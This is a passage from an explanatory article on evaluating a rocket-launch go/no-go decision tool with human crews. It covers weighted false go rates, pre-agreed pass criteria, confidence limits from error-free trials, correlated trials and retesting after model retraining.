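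The test deliberately includes far more tool errors than a real launch would, so the results need weighting. Suppose the earlier stages suggest that the tool detects a fraction *d* of faults. If *b* is the share of faulty rockets that crews launch after a correct "no-go", and *a* is the share they launch after a wrong "go", the expected false go rate is

*d* × *b* + (1 − *d*) × *a*.

Suppose *d* is 95%, and crews launch after one of the 20 correct "no-go" displays and eight of the 20 wrong "go" displays. Then *b* is 5%, *a* is 40%, and the expected false go rate is 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 40%, or 6.75%. If the same crews miss nine of 60 equally difficult faults without the tool, their rate is 15%, so the tool helps. Pooling the 40 runs would give a rate of 22.5% and make the tool look harmful.

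This result is fragile. If crews had launched after three correct "no-go" displays instead of one, the rate with the tool would be 16.25%, worse than without it. The tool would also do more harm than good if it missed more than about 29% of faults, and the estimate of its miss rate comes mostly from simulations.

### Deciding in advance what counts as a pass

After months of work on a tool, its developers can always find a reason to excuse one bad run. The launch director, the safety official and the testers should therefore agree on the pass criteria before the first crew sits down. For this test, they might require that:

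- no crew launches a faulty rocket after a correct "no-go"
- crews launch after no more than two of the 20 wrong "go" displays
- crews scrub after no more than four of the 20 wrong "no-go" displays
- at least nine of the ten crews stop in time when the tool is blank, and at least nine when it is late
- the weighted false go rate is lower than the rate without the tool
- average workload rises by no more than 10 points out of 100
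- awareness scores fall by no more than five percentage points

In the example above, crews launched after one correct "no-go" and eight wrong "go" displays. The tool would fail the test, even though it more than halved the estimated false go rate. Failing it is reasonable because that rate would rise quickly if the real tool missed more faults than expected. The company could improve the display or the training and test again.

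The criteria also need a rule about repeat tests. If crews ignore 10% of correct warnings on average, they still have a 12% chance of passing a test that requires them to ignore none in 20 independent runs. With three attempts, the chance of passing at least once rises to 32%. A second test should use new scenarios and, if possible, new crews, and the company should also report the failed test.

A strict criterion can also reject a good tool. Even if crews would ignore only 2% of correct warnings, a third of such tests would include at least one ignored warning. Like a launch team, the company has to decide which mistake it would rather make, in this case rejecting a good tool or accepting a bad one. Rejecting a good tool is usually the less serious mistake because the team keeps its present methods.

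### Why a perfect score proves so little

If crews make no errors in *n* independent trials, the true error rate could still be as high as *p*, where

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

If the true error rate were higher than *p*, the chance of a perfect score on *n* trials would be less than 5%, which is what 95% confidence means here. For small error rates, *p* is roughly 3 divided by *n*.

| Independent trials without an error | Highest true error rate at 95% confidence |
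|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The worked test includes only 20 wrong "go" displays. Even if crews caught all of them, their long-run miss rate could still be as high as one in seven. More trials would lower that limit, but any error would raise it. With one error in 60 trials, the true rate could be as high as 7.7%.

Formal full-launch simulations are too rare to measure how often a team misses a wrong "go". The Artemis team had reached its 24th terminal count simulation by 10 December 2025, according to NASA's *Artemis II 23rd Cryo Simulation and 24th Terminal Count Simulation* (2025). If every simulation had included a wrong "go" and the team had caught each one, the true miss rate could still have been nearly 12%. At one simulation a month, 299 trials would take almost 25 years. Short countdowns with small crews are the only practical way to run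 that many.

These figures are also valid only if the trials are independent, which they aren't when the same crew repeats them. A propulsion engineer who always compares two pressure readings may catch every wrong "go" about a valve. Ten successes by that engineer mostly reflect one person's habits, so they are weak evidence that the engineer on the next shift would do the same. Crews also learn from each run and become more suspicious of the tool.

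Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective number of trials. If each crew does *m* trials and *r* is the correlation between results from the same crew, then *n* trials are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*).

Suppose *r* is 0.2. If 30 crews do two trials each, their 60 trials are equivalent to 50 independent ones. If six crews do ten each, the 60 trials are equivalent to about 21, and the true error rate could be as high as 13% even if the crews make no errors. If one crew does all 60, they are equivalent to fewer than five, and the true rate could be almost 50% even with no errors. The formula is only approximate, particularly with so few crews, but it shows why adding crews is better than adding trials per crew.

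To show that crews miss fewer than 5% of wrong "go" displays, with two trials per crew and the same correlation, a company would need 36 crews (216 operators in crews of six) and no errors. To show a rate below 1%, it would need 180 crews. Few companies could find that many certified people, but they could include former operators and test engineers individually, with actors in the other positions. Individual testing gives more independent results for the same number of people, but it can't show whether a colleague would have caught the mistake.

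For the most hazardous flights, section 450.145 requires a flight safety system to have a design reliability of 0.999 at 95% confidence, which would take 2,995 trials without a failure to show by testing alone. Engineers can combine tests with analysis of the design and its components, but nobody can analyse a propulsion engineer's attention in the same way. A company that needs a false go rate of one in a thousand therefore shouldn't rely on an operator to catch the tool's mistakes.

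If developers retrain the model, the new version may fail on different faults, and operators may find its mistakes harder to notice. Replays can quickly show which answers have changed. If the new version makes a kind of mistake that operators have never seen, the company needs to test the operators on it, because their earlier successes don't show that they would catch it.
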